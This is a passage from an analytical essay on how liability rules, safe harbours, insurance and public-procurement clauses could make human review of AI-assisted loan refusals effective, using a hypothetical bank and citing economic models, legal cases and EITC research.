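If *A* is below *k*, he never checks. An unreliable system still guesses right half the time, so its recommendations are right more often than this reliability figure suggests. With the values that De Chiara and colleagues use in an illustration (*V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2), the formulas give these results:

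| Operator's share of the harm | How often the AI must be right for the operator to check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 57% to 95% |
| 75% | 55% to 90% |
| 50% or less | Never checks |

In this example, splitting liability equally between the operator and the developer ends checking altogether. Even an operator who bears all the liability stops checking once the AI is right about 95% of the time, because checking then costs more than it saves. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour operator liability only while it leads to worthwhile checking, and developer liability once the technology is good enough not to need checking.

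These results assume that the liable party always pays in full and that the developer's investment is hidden. If operators could see how accurate each system was, they would pay more for a better one, and operator liability alone would give both sides the right incentives. Requiring developers to publish independently tested error rates could therefore partly substitute for making them liable.

In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model how to divide liability between an AI system's user and its developer. Full liability on the user is best if the user judges the system's accuracy correctly. A user who overestimates it makes too little effort, and the developer can exploit the mistake when choosing how accurate to make the system. Moving some liability to the developer can then help. But in an earlier version of the model, *Advisory algorithms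 and liability rules* (2022), they found that strict liability on the developer alone stopped the user from exercising judgment at all. Holding the developer liable only if the system fell below a minimum quality generally worked best. Both versions assume that users and developers can afford to pay damages.

This suggests that Alder, as the lender, should pay the applicant and then be able to recover money from the developer if the software fell below an agreed or legally required standard. The applicant would not have to work out who made the mistake, and Alder would keep most of its reason to check.

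Mayrhofer reaches a similar conclusion about the deployer on legal grounds. The enterprise organises the work, and it is usually easier for the victim to identify than the individual reviewer and better able to pay. Under German case law, a firm must take precautions that are possible and reasonable, and Mayrhofer uses experiments to show which ones are possible. In one, physicians diagnosed about 77% of radiology cases correctly without AI, but about 55% when an AI gave them wrong advice. They seemed to ignore wrong advice more often when it came after their own assessment.

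In another experiment, participants compared the lengths of simple objects. Those who received no advice were right 98% of the time. Others followed wrong advice in about 27% of tasks when they thought it came from an AI, and in 19% when they thought it came from people. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often when a second AI gave the right answer. A court could ask why a bank that knew of such results had not made its officers record their own view before seeing the AI's advice.

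Mayrhofer starts with the Hand formula to decide which precautions are reasonable, but would expect more of a wealthy market leader than of a start-up. Human control matters more when the person and the system judge the case in different ways, such as when an officer phones the applicant. The approach depends on judges being able to use this research and on victims being able to find out how the firm organised its reviews. Precautions can also conflict, since a reviewer who gains experience with a system may learn its weaknesses or become complacent.

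### How liability can backfire

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the term to the crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people do badly.

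Alder could do something similar by making officers certify that they examined every file while setting a quota too high for them to do so. After a lawsuit, the bank could discipline the officer and leave the quota in place. The law can discourage this by holding the bank liable for how it organises review and by barring it from recovering damages from an officer who followed its instructions.

Liability can also make agreement with the AI the safest choice. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a physician who chooses between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one that suits some patients better. They compare today's rule, under which the standard treatment protects the physician, with a proposed rule that makes the AI's recommendation the standard of care:

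| AI recommends | Physician chooses | Liable for harm today? | Liable if the AI sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes, but less than without AI | No |

Under the proposed rule, a physician who follows the AI is never liable. In lending, the same rule would protect an officer who confirmed every refusal from liability. Neither of the two medical rules is better for every patient. Under both, physicians use the AI in easy cases, where it adds little, and may avoid it in harder ones, where a recommendation they disagree with could later count against them. For the same reason, a more accurate AI can make them less willing to consult it for some patients. These results assume that physicians care about income and liability as well as their patients,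 and that they earn money from using the AI.

An experiment with mock jurors partly supports this picture. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they did not judge the physician less harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. Jurors may therefore be more lenient toward doctors who follow nonstandard AI advice than the current formal rule suggests.

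In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI flagged it. That 73% fell to 49% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. In a similar story about lung cancer, the AI's warning raised the share siding with the patient from 65% to 79%, and information about false alarms made less difference.

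These participants read short stories online and did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, a professional who expects such reactions has a reason to agree with the AI even when her own judgment differs. Courts could reduce this pressure by letting jurors hear how often the AI is wrong. At Alder, the bank could record the same figures and use them when judging officers whose overrides turn out badly.

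A firm may also escape liability by removing the person. Dai and Singh describe a division of liability in medicine in which the developer is liable for an autonomous system and the physician is liable for one that only assists. A clinic that pays its physicians' claims would then have a reason to choose the autonomous system even if a physician would catch some of its errors. To avoid this, a law can make the firm that deploys the system equally liable whether or not a person took part in the decision.

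Moderate liability may be worse for the people it is meant to protect than either very low or high liability. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, study a US rule on discriminatory clinical algorithms, under which physicians can be liable if they rely on a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. As liability rises, physicians at first use the tool less for those patients. At higher levels, the developer, which is paid for each use, makes the tool more accurate for the group, and physicians use it more again. The result depends on the developer responding this way, and a lender that buys only a small share of a developer's software may have little influence over its design.

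### European directives and American lawsuits

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the directive lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

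This will help a patient injured by defective diagnostic software, but it would do little for the van owner. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so it generally does not cover a bank that merely uses the software badly.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. If a defendant refused to disclose evidence, a court would have presumed a breach of duty, and in some cases it could also have presumed a causal link to the AI's output. The Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Mayrhofer points out that a recital in the draft excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given advice. A European firm like Alder could therefore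 have argued that the directive did not cover the refusal because its officer had signed it, even if she had examined nothing.

In the United States, applicants and patients mostly rely on older laws. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. Another law professor, Anat Lior, argues that they can sometimes do this without showing how the AI works internally. For example, a court can infer fault when an autonomous car runs a red light. It is harder to tell from outside that a loan was wrongly refused.

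Health insurers such as Cigna have faced some of the most prominent cases against deployers. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota ruled that families could sue UnitedHealth for breach of contract over its alleged use of an algorithm, nH Predict, to end coverage of nursing care. The judge dismissed most of their other claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. That case, like Cigna's, depends partly on what the insurer had promised about who would make the decision, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually has no such contract.

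*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a developer can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for jobs at other companies. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found that Workday could be its customers' agent if they had delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

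In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, Law and the Workplace reported in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law does not let applicants challenge practices that merely have a worse effect on older people, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim. In June the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Wiessner's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Mobley has yet to prove that the software discriminated.

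The agency theory gives vendors and their customers opposite incentives. A vendor can argue that it performs no hiring function if its contract requires the customer to confirm every rejection, and a token reviewer would satisfy that clause. The customer is more likely to share liability with the vendor if it leaves the decision to the software. Courts can weaken both incentives by looking at who actually made the decision.

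Lyons, a law professor who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, objects to special liability rules for AI. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that a biased supervisor does the same harm as a badly designed algorithm. Lyons adds that extra penalties for using AI would discourage systems that decide more fairly than people, and that large companies could bear the costs more easily than start-ups. This is a good reason to make Alder liable for every wrong refusal, whether an officer or the software caused it. It is a weaker objection to rules on evidence, because an applicant can question an officer under oath but not a credit score.

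### A safe harbour that rewards good review

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The firm knows in advance what it must do, which negligence law often leaves unclear until a trial. According to Htin, Texas protects developers that follow the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another nationally recognised framework. A similar rule for deployers could protect a bank that documented its review of each file.

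Such a rule could easily reward paperwork. Suppose expected liability is $1,507 per uncaught error, which exposes Alder to about $59 per file under token review. A two-minute checklist that removed all of that liability would cost the bank $2.67 in officers' time. Effective review would cost $29.60 and give it no additional protection. The bank would choose the checklist, and applicants would lose both careful review and their right to compensation.

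De Chiara and colleagues find this problem in their model when the operator can escape liability by proving that he checked. If a court cannot verify what the check found, and the operator has little reputation to lose, he may check and then take the risky action regardless of the result. If the court can verify the result, he loses his protection when the check reveals a fault. For low-risk actions, he may then prefer a check that seldom finds anything to a good one.

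A better safe harbour would reduce the penalty without removing compensation. Suppose again that 3% of wrongly refused applicants recover. Alder pays each of them $5,000 if its review was careful and a higher sum if it was not. Over 100 files, careful review costs an extra $2,893 and leaves two uncaught errors, for which the bank expects to pay $300. Token review leaves 3.92 errors. The higher sum must therefore be at least

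($2,893 + $300) / (3.92 × 0.03) ≈ $27,200,

or a little over five times the harm instead of ten. This is more likely to survive in court, and applicants still receive compensation when a careful officer makes a mistake. But the court must be able to tell careful review from token review. The bank should have to show how many known errors its officers catch, since a file full of completed checklists would prove very little.

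### Firms that cannot pay, and their insurers

A large award does not deter a firm that cannot pay it. If 3% of wrongly refused applicants recover $50,200 each, token review costs Alder about $5.9 million a year in damages and effective review about $3 million. A start-up making the same number of decisions with only $1 million in assets would lose everything either way, so it would have no reason to pay for careful review. Economists call such firms judgment-proof. Lawmakers can require them to hold more capital or buy insurance before they make these decisions.

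Insurance makes compensation more reliable but can weaken the incentive to review. Suppose Alder's insurer pays 90% of each claim and charges the same premium however well the officers work. The bank then directly pays only about $151 of the $1,507 expected liability per uncaught error. If the premium reflected the catch rate, the insurer could offer a discount of up to $26 per file for effective review, which would again give the bank a reason to choose effective review.

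Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models firms that promise to pay clients when their people fail to catch an AI error. A firm with skilled reviewers expects to pay less often, so it can afford a promise that a careless competitor cannot. The range of contracts over which such a promise separates good firms from bad ones depends on

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's capacity, *λ* is the insurer's markup and *q* is the probability that its audit reveals how good the reviewers are. If the insurer never audits, *q* is zero and additional cover does nothing to widen the range. The model assumes that an insurer can learn this from records such as staff rosters and training logs, which a bank could also fill with token reviews.

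Bauer reports that some insurers began excluding generative AI from general liability policies in January 2026, while others offered specialised AI policies with limits in the tens of millions. Snape (2026) reports in *AI exclusions split the EPL market as hiring bias litigation advances* that insurers covering employers against claims by workers and applicants are divided over AI exclusions. A conventional scoring model like Alder's may fall outside an exclusion written for generative AI.

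An exclusion could make a wealthy bank more careful, because the bank would again pay for its own mistakes. At a firm with few assets, it could leave applicants without compensation and do little to improve review. Snape (2026), in *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI*, reports that underwriters are paying more attention to human oversight and vendor contracts because of new limits on automated employment decisions. But an insurer might ask only whether a person approves each decision, and Alder could truthfully answer yes even if its officers spent 30 seconds on each file. If a government requires lenders to carry insurance, it should also require insurers to test a sample of reviews and charge more when officers miss errors.

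## Putting human review into public contracts

A government that buys services can ask for proof of good review before it pays. Suppose a federal agency lends its own money to self-employed people and hires Alder Bank to decide their applications. Under this contract, Alder's software recommends 10,000 refusals a year, with the same error rate and officers as assumed earlier. Because the money is the agency's, the agency rather than Alder loses $1,000 on each wrong reversal. Effective review therefore costs Alder only $19.33 more per file than token review, all of it for officers' time.

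### How a buyer's terms reach the officer's desk

The agency can first limit bidding, for example to lenders whose officers catch at least 30% of the errors in a trial set of files. If the technical specification, which describes the service, then requires only "human review", a lender that plans to spend 15 minutes on each file has to compete on price with one that plans to spend 30 seconds.

The way an agency scores bids can also favour the careless bank. Suppose the agency gives up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality, and handling a refusal costs $10 before any review. The careless bank bids $10.67 and gets all 60 price points. The careful bank bids $30 and gets 60 × 10.67 / 30, or 21.3. If the agency judges quality by written plans, both banks can submit an excellent one, and the careless bank wins easily. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids,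 according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026), so software may even score the plans.

Now suppose the agency awards the quality points in proportion to each bank's catch rate in a trial. The careful bank catches 50% of errors and gets 40 points, while the careless one catches 2% and gets 1.6. The careless bank still wins, with a total of 61.6 points to 61.3. It would lose if the agency first excluded every bidder below a minimum catch rate.

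After awarding the contract, the agency can bar Alder from starting work until its officers pass an acceptance test. But the bank can send its best officers to the test and give the job to others, so the agency has to keep testing once work begins. The payment terms determine whether careful work is profitable. The agency can also threaten to end the contract if it could find another lender to take over.

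### The product and the rest of the supplier's business

These terms wouldn't help the van owner, who applied to Alder for an ordinary loan. The agency could also demand effective review of the bank's 100,000 private refusals, but that would cost Alder about $2.9 million a year. The bank wouldn't bid unless the contract earned it more than that. Conditions on a supplier's whole business are therefore more likely to work on firms that depend heavily on public contracts.

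Recent US policy has moved towards regulating only the AI that the government buys. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. An early draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have made contractors disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final version applies only when the government is buying AI and generally leaves out tools that contractors use internally.

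### What US agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets rules for agencies' own use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to credit, housing or employment. It presumes that AI used to decide applications for federal loans is high-impact. A system stays in this category even if a person reviews its output. But an official can remove it by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for the decision, and an agency whose officers sign every refusal may be tempted to do so.

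Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test the system and have an impact assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop it. The agency must also train the system's operators and ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memorandum doesn't specify how long the person reviewing a decision should have, what evidence they should see or whether they can reverse the system's output. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

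An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it each year, and the agency must generally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, though agencies must still follow the requirements where practicable.

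The Office of Management and Budget's companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), directs agencies to write these practices into contracts for high-impact AI. Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly. When the agency runs its own tests, it must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and be kept from the vendor. The same method would work well for testing loan officers, but the memorandum applies it only to AI systems. It encourages agencies to link pay to performance and warns them to check that their measures reflect the outcomes they want. Contracts must also include protections that make it easier to change vendors, without which Alder would have little reason to fear losing the work.

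M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", meaning at its own option. If the agency hired Alder to decide loans and the contract did not mention software, the bank could argue that the memorandum did not cover its scoring model. Agencies must consider whether to make bidders disclose such use. The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors have trouble telling at what stage of a purchase to assess an AI system's risks.

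GSA's final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers large language models and products that include one as a material feature. It would not cover Alder's conventional scoring model, but it could cover an AI agent that assembled loan files for the agency.

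The early draft's "Human Oversight" paragraph required a way for the government to oversee the system, intervene and trace its actions. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the final clause requires a summary of the system's recorded actions, the sources it retrieved and human-reviewer access. This requirement applies only as far as the system performs and records those functions, and a supplier that lacks a required capability can make its best efforts to develop it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to a similar duty in the June draft because companies that build products on other firms' models cannot force those firms to disclose intermediate steps.

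Under the final clause, the government can run its own tests on the system as its staff use it, and can suspend use at any time. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation. Will reports that if the government ends an order because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor is liable for shutdown costs only up to 25% of the order. These powers help an agency deal with a bad model but give it much less control over an official who approves whatever the model recommends.

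### Canada's impact levels and the EU's model clauses

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, is more specific about when a person must decide. A federal department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Decisions at Level I have little effect and are easy to reverse, while those at Level IV have very serious effects that may be permanent. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV people must take part at defined points and make the final decision.

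As argued earlier, review is most valuable where a mistake does the most harm. Unless a system is still in a test environment, the department must publish its assessment, obtain outside review if the system is higher-impact, and secure the right to examine and test any software it licenses. But an official can still make the "final decision" after spending 30 seconds on a file, so a department that wants effective review has to ask for more in its contracts.

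In the EU, a group of public buyers working with the European Commission updated its model clauses for AI purchases in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must also provide documentation, keep logs, allow audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions. The clauses are voluntary. A city can put them into a contract now, although the AI Act's duties for uses such as lending and hiring won't apply until December 2027. The clauses mainly bind the supplier, so the city still has to give its staff enough time to review cases.

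### What affirmative-action duties achieved

For almost 60 years, the US government used its contracts to change how firms hired across their whole business. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred contractors from discriminating and required them to take affirmative action. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to write a plan for recruiting and promoting women and minorities. If a firm refused to comply, the government could bar it from future contracts.

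In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller compared workplaces before and after these duties first applied to them. Five years after the duties took effect at a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the firm stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that this was partly because the duties had led employers to screen applicants better.

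Fidan Ana Kurtulus reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from data on more than 100,000 large firms between 1973 and 2003. Black and Native American workers gained the most. Much of the gains came within four years of a firm winning a contract, and they lasted after the contract ended. Progress was fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, then slowed considerably. Firms choose whether to seek public contracts, so some of these changes may have had other causes. But tracking the same employers over time makes the results more convincing than a simple comparison of contractors with other firms.

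The gains came despite light enforcement. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the Labor Department evaluated only about 2% of contractors' workplaces each year. About 85% of the contractors it selected for evaluation in 2015 did not submit their plans within 30 days of being asked. A contract condition can evidently change what firms do even when many are slow to submit the paperwork.

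Careful review would probably not survive the end of a contract as well as a better method of screening job applicants, which can keep benefiting the employer. Effective review of private applications would cost Alder another $28.93 per file, so the bank would have a reason to shorten reviews as soon as it could, even if it kept its trained officers and better screens for a while.

President Trump revoked the 1965 order on January 21, 2025, but let contractors keep following it for 90 days. Separate duties towards veterans and disabled workers survived because Congress had written them into statutes. A requirement for human review that rested only on an executive order could be revoked as quickly. Trump's order also required agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. Contractors had to agree that their compliance with that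 law was material to payment for the purposes of the False Claims Act.

### False certification

Under the False Claims Act, a firm that knowingly makes a false statement material to a federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Cybersecurity is a close precedent because defence contractors have had to score themselves on how well they protect government data. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. It did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.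 Later that year, the Defense Department began phasing in rules that will require many contractors to get an independent assessment.

To win a similar case over token review, the government would have to prove that:

- Alder made a false statement. If the contract required only that "a person approves each refusal", a 30-second approval would make the bank's invoice true. An invoice stating that officers had examined the evidence in each file would be false.
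- Alder knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the risk. A manager's email setting a target of 900 files a day would help to prove this, but one officer secretly skipping files might not.
- The statement was material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a term a condition of payment does not settle this. If the agency knew about the 30-second reviews and kept paying, that would be strong evidence that they did not matter to it.

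Suppose Alder charges the agency $25 for each careful review, or $250,000 a year, but provides token review instead, saving $193,300 in officers' time. If a court treated those reviews as worthless, triple damages would be $750,000, so the threat would deter the bank only if it expected at least a 26% chance of having to pay. The penalties for each invoice would lower that figure somewhat. Few inspectors could create such a high risk, but an officer who reported the bank could receive between $112,500 and $225,000. These penalties and rewards would not help Alder's private applicants, because no federal money pays for their reviews.

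### A specimen clause

For Alder's contract, the agency could use a clause like this:

1. A reviewer spends at least five minutes examining a file before confirming a refusal. The supplier employs enough reviewers to spend an average of 15 minutes on each.
2. The reviewer can see every record the software used, contact the applicant, and reverse a refusal without a manager's approval.
3. Each year the agency places 400 seeded cases among the real files without identifying them. Refusal is wrong in half of them and right in the other half.
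4. For each real refusal reviewed, the agency pays 50 cents for every percentage point of the catch rate in that year's seeded cases. It deducts $2.40 for every percentage point of correct refusals that reviewers overturned in those cases. The payment cannot fall below zero.
5. Each invoice states how long reviewers spent on the files and certifies that they examined the evidence. The agency may end the contract if the yearly catch rate is below 30%.

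The amounts in the payment term come from Alder's earlier figures. Each percentage point of the catch rate prevents $2 of harm per file, and each percentage point of false reversals costs $9.60. The clause pays or deducts a quarter of these amounts. Effective review would therefore earn the bank

50 × $0.50 − 1 × $2.40 = $22.60

per file and cost it $20. Token review would earn $1 and cost $0.67, so Alder would make $2.60 per file from careful work and only 33 cents from careless work. If its officers approved everyone, the deductions would wipe out the payment.

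The clause also rewards sensible decisions about doubtful files. In effect, it pays Alder $1,250 for correcting a wrong refusal and charges it $250 for reversing a correct one. The bank would therefore want officers to overturn a refusal whenever the chance that it was wrong exceeded 250 / (1,250 + 250), or about 17%, which is the threshold that minimises total harm.

Alder could still satisfy parts of the clause without reviewing files properly:

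| Requirement | Empty compliance | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | An officer leaves ten files open while doing other work | Let officers open only one file at a time and log what they examine |
| Access to evidence | Officers may phone applicants but have no time to do so | Limit each officer to 32 files a day |
| Seeded cases | The bank spots likely test files and sends them to its best officer | Submit test files like ordinary applications and assign all files at random |
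| Payment for the catch rate | Officers look only for the kinds of error used in earlier tests | Change the errors every year |
| Review of every refusal | A chatbot persuades weak applicants not to apply | Count discouraging an applicant as a refusal |

The minimum review time is the easiest term to meet without careful review, and it would add little if the seeded cases worked perfectly. Its main value is legal. If Alder certifies five-minute reviews and its own logs record 30-second ones, a lawyer can prove that the statement was false without showing what any officer was thinking.

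The payment term needs revising whenever the software changes. If the error rate fell to 0.4%, the agency would still pay $22.60 for each review, although each would prevent only $10 of harm. The agency should then be able to limit review to the riskiest files without renegotiating the whole contract. The agency also has to pay for the seeded cases used to test the reviews. If an official earning $80 an hour took an hour to prepare each of the 400 cases, the cases would cost $32,000 a year, compared with $226,000 for the reviews. On a contract with only 1,000 refusals, the same 400 cases would cost more than the reviews, so agencies with small programmes would need to share test cases.

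## What the Earned Income Tax Credit shows about paying for behaviour

Public contract terms affect only firms that want the government's business. A subsidy could also reach a lender such as Alder Bank, which gets most of its income from private customers, but governments have little experience of paying firms to review AI decisions. The United States has far more experience of paying people to work. Since 1975 it has topped up the earnings of low-paid workers through the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). About 25 million recipients received $60.3 billion in 2020, according to *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

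The credit pays workers rather than firms, and a parent deciding whether to take a job has little in common with a bank setting a quota. But firms, like workers, should respond most when the rule is clear and they can easily change the number they report. Firms employ accountants to read the rules, so they may respond faster than parents do. Some of the money may also end up with people the government didn't intend to pay.

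### How the credit grows and shrinks

Suppose the van owner is unmarried and has two children. In 2026 the credit pays her 40 cents for each dollar she earns up to $18,290 (the phase-in), where it reaches its maximum of $7,316. It stays there until her income reaches $23,890 (the plateau), then shrinks by about 21 cents for each additional dollar (the phase-out) and disappears at $58,629.

| Earnings | Credit | Effect of earning one more dollar |
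|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,000 | Credit rises by 40 cents |
| $20,000 | $7,316 | No change |
| $30,000 | $6,029 | Credit falls by 21 cents |
| $45,000 | $2,870 | Credit falls by 21 cents |

A worker who qualifies for the credit gets the money even if she owes no income tax, usually in one payment after she files her return. A family with three or more children can receive up to $8,231, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency.

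The decision to work at all depends on the whole credit. If the van owner had no job and took one paying $20,000, she would receive a credit of $7,316 on top of her wages. Once she is working, her choice of hours depends on how the credit changes with each extra dollar she earns. If she already earned $30,000 and worked more to earn $35,000, her credit would fall by $1,053. The credit should therefore draw people into work, but it may discourage those in the phase-out range from working more.

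### Whether it brought more people into work

Eissa and Liebman (1996), in *Labor Supply Response to the Earned Income Tax Credit*, studied the 1986 expansion of the credit. They compared single mothers, who could get the larger credit, with single women without children, who could not. Between 1984–1986 and 1988–1990, the share of mothers in the labour force rose by up to 2.8 percentage points relative to the other women. Mothers who already had jobs did not change their hours. The comparison is valid only if participation would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, but about 95% of the childless women were already in the labour force, so their participation had little room to rise.

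Meyer and Rosenbaum (2001) studied single mothers' employment from 1984 to 1996 in *Welfare, the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the Labor Supply of Single Mothers*, using differences in taxes and welfare benefits between states, years and family sizes. They attributed roughly 60% of the increase in employment to the EITC and other tax changes. For many years, most economists accepted that the credit had a sizeable effect on employment.

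Kleven (2024), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, re-examined the credit's expansions and found that about 500 estimates of their effect on employment were spread evenly around zero. The "extensive margin" is the decision to work at all. Only the 1993 expansion, which raised the phase-in rate for two children from 19.5% to 40%, coincided with a large increase in employment. But in those years states also began limiting cash welfare and requiring recipients to work, and the economy was booming. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleven found that single mothers who were eligible for the credit but unaffected by welfare reform did not respond. One likely reason is that many people did not understand how the credit worked.

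Other economists disagree. Schanzenbach and Strain (2021), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, re-examined the federal expansions and still found that they brought more unmarried mothers into work. Bastian (2020), in *The Rise of Working Mothers and the 1975 Earned Income Tax Credit*, estimated that the original credit raised mothers' employment by about 6%. The dispute is largely over which women make a fair comparison and how to allow for the state of the economy.

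A randomised trial avoids that dispute, though the best-known one tested a different group. In New York, the research organisation MDRC offered a bonus of up to $2,000 a year for three years to half of about 6,000 low-income single adults without dependent children. The offer raised their employment by about two percentage points. When MDRC repeated the trial in Atlanta, employment did not rise. I think a modest effect in some places is more likely than the large effect economists once accepted or no effect at all.

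Even Eissa and Liebman's estimate implies a large windfall, meaning subsidy paid for something the recipient would have done anyway. About 73% of the single mothers were already in the labour force. If all of them qualified, about 26 mothers already in the labour force received the larger credit for each one it drew in. That may be acceptable in a programme that also exists to relieve poverty. A subsidy for human review has no such second purpose, so paying a bank that already reviews its files properly would only add to its profits.

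### Why reported incomes cluster at one point

The credit has a much clearer effect on the incomes people report. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found that tax returns bunch around the income at which the phase-in ends. Almost all of the bunching was among people with self-employment income, and Saez found none among people who earned only wages.

An employer reports a worker's wages to the IRS, so the worker cannot easily change the figure. A self-employed person reports her own receipts and expenses. Suppose the van owner makes $12,000 but reports $18,290 by leaving out some of her expenses. Her credit rises by $2,516. She also owes about $890 more in self-employment tax, which takes roughly 14 cents of each dollar of profit, so she comes out about $1,600 ahead. Reporting more than $18,290 would raise her tax but not her credit. If she really made $30,000, she could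 gain about $2,900 by hiding enough cash income to report the same $18,290. (These sums leave out other credits and some smaller adjustments.) People with very different true incomes can therefore gain by reporting the same amount.

Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*, found much more bunching in some places than in others and used the amount in each area as a measure of how well people there understood the credit. They then looked at wage earners who became eligible for a much larger credit when they had a first child. Where bunching was common, these parents changed their earnings more to get a larger credit, mainly by earning more in the phase-in range.

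Some people did change how much they worked, and they were the ones most likely to know the rule. This fits Kleven's explanation for the weak effect on employment. But random audits indicate that much of the bunching among the self-employed came from misreporting rather than changes in work.

A bank would report its own reviews much as a self-employed person reports her own profit. Suppose a government paid Alder $20 for every review the bank recorded as lasting at least 15 minutes. A 30-second review costs $0.67, so a false entry would earn the bank $19.33, or about $1.9 million over 100,000 refusals. An honest review would cost $29.60, so Alder would lose $9.60 on it. I expect recorded times would cluster just above 15 minutes. The government should instead pay for something that it measures itself or that a party with no stake in the payment reports.

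### How much of the credit employers capture

If the credit brings more people into low-paid work, employers have more applicants and can offer lower wages. Economists use the term incidence for who ends up with a subsidy after wages and prices adjust.

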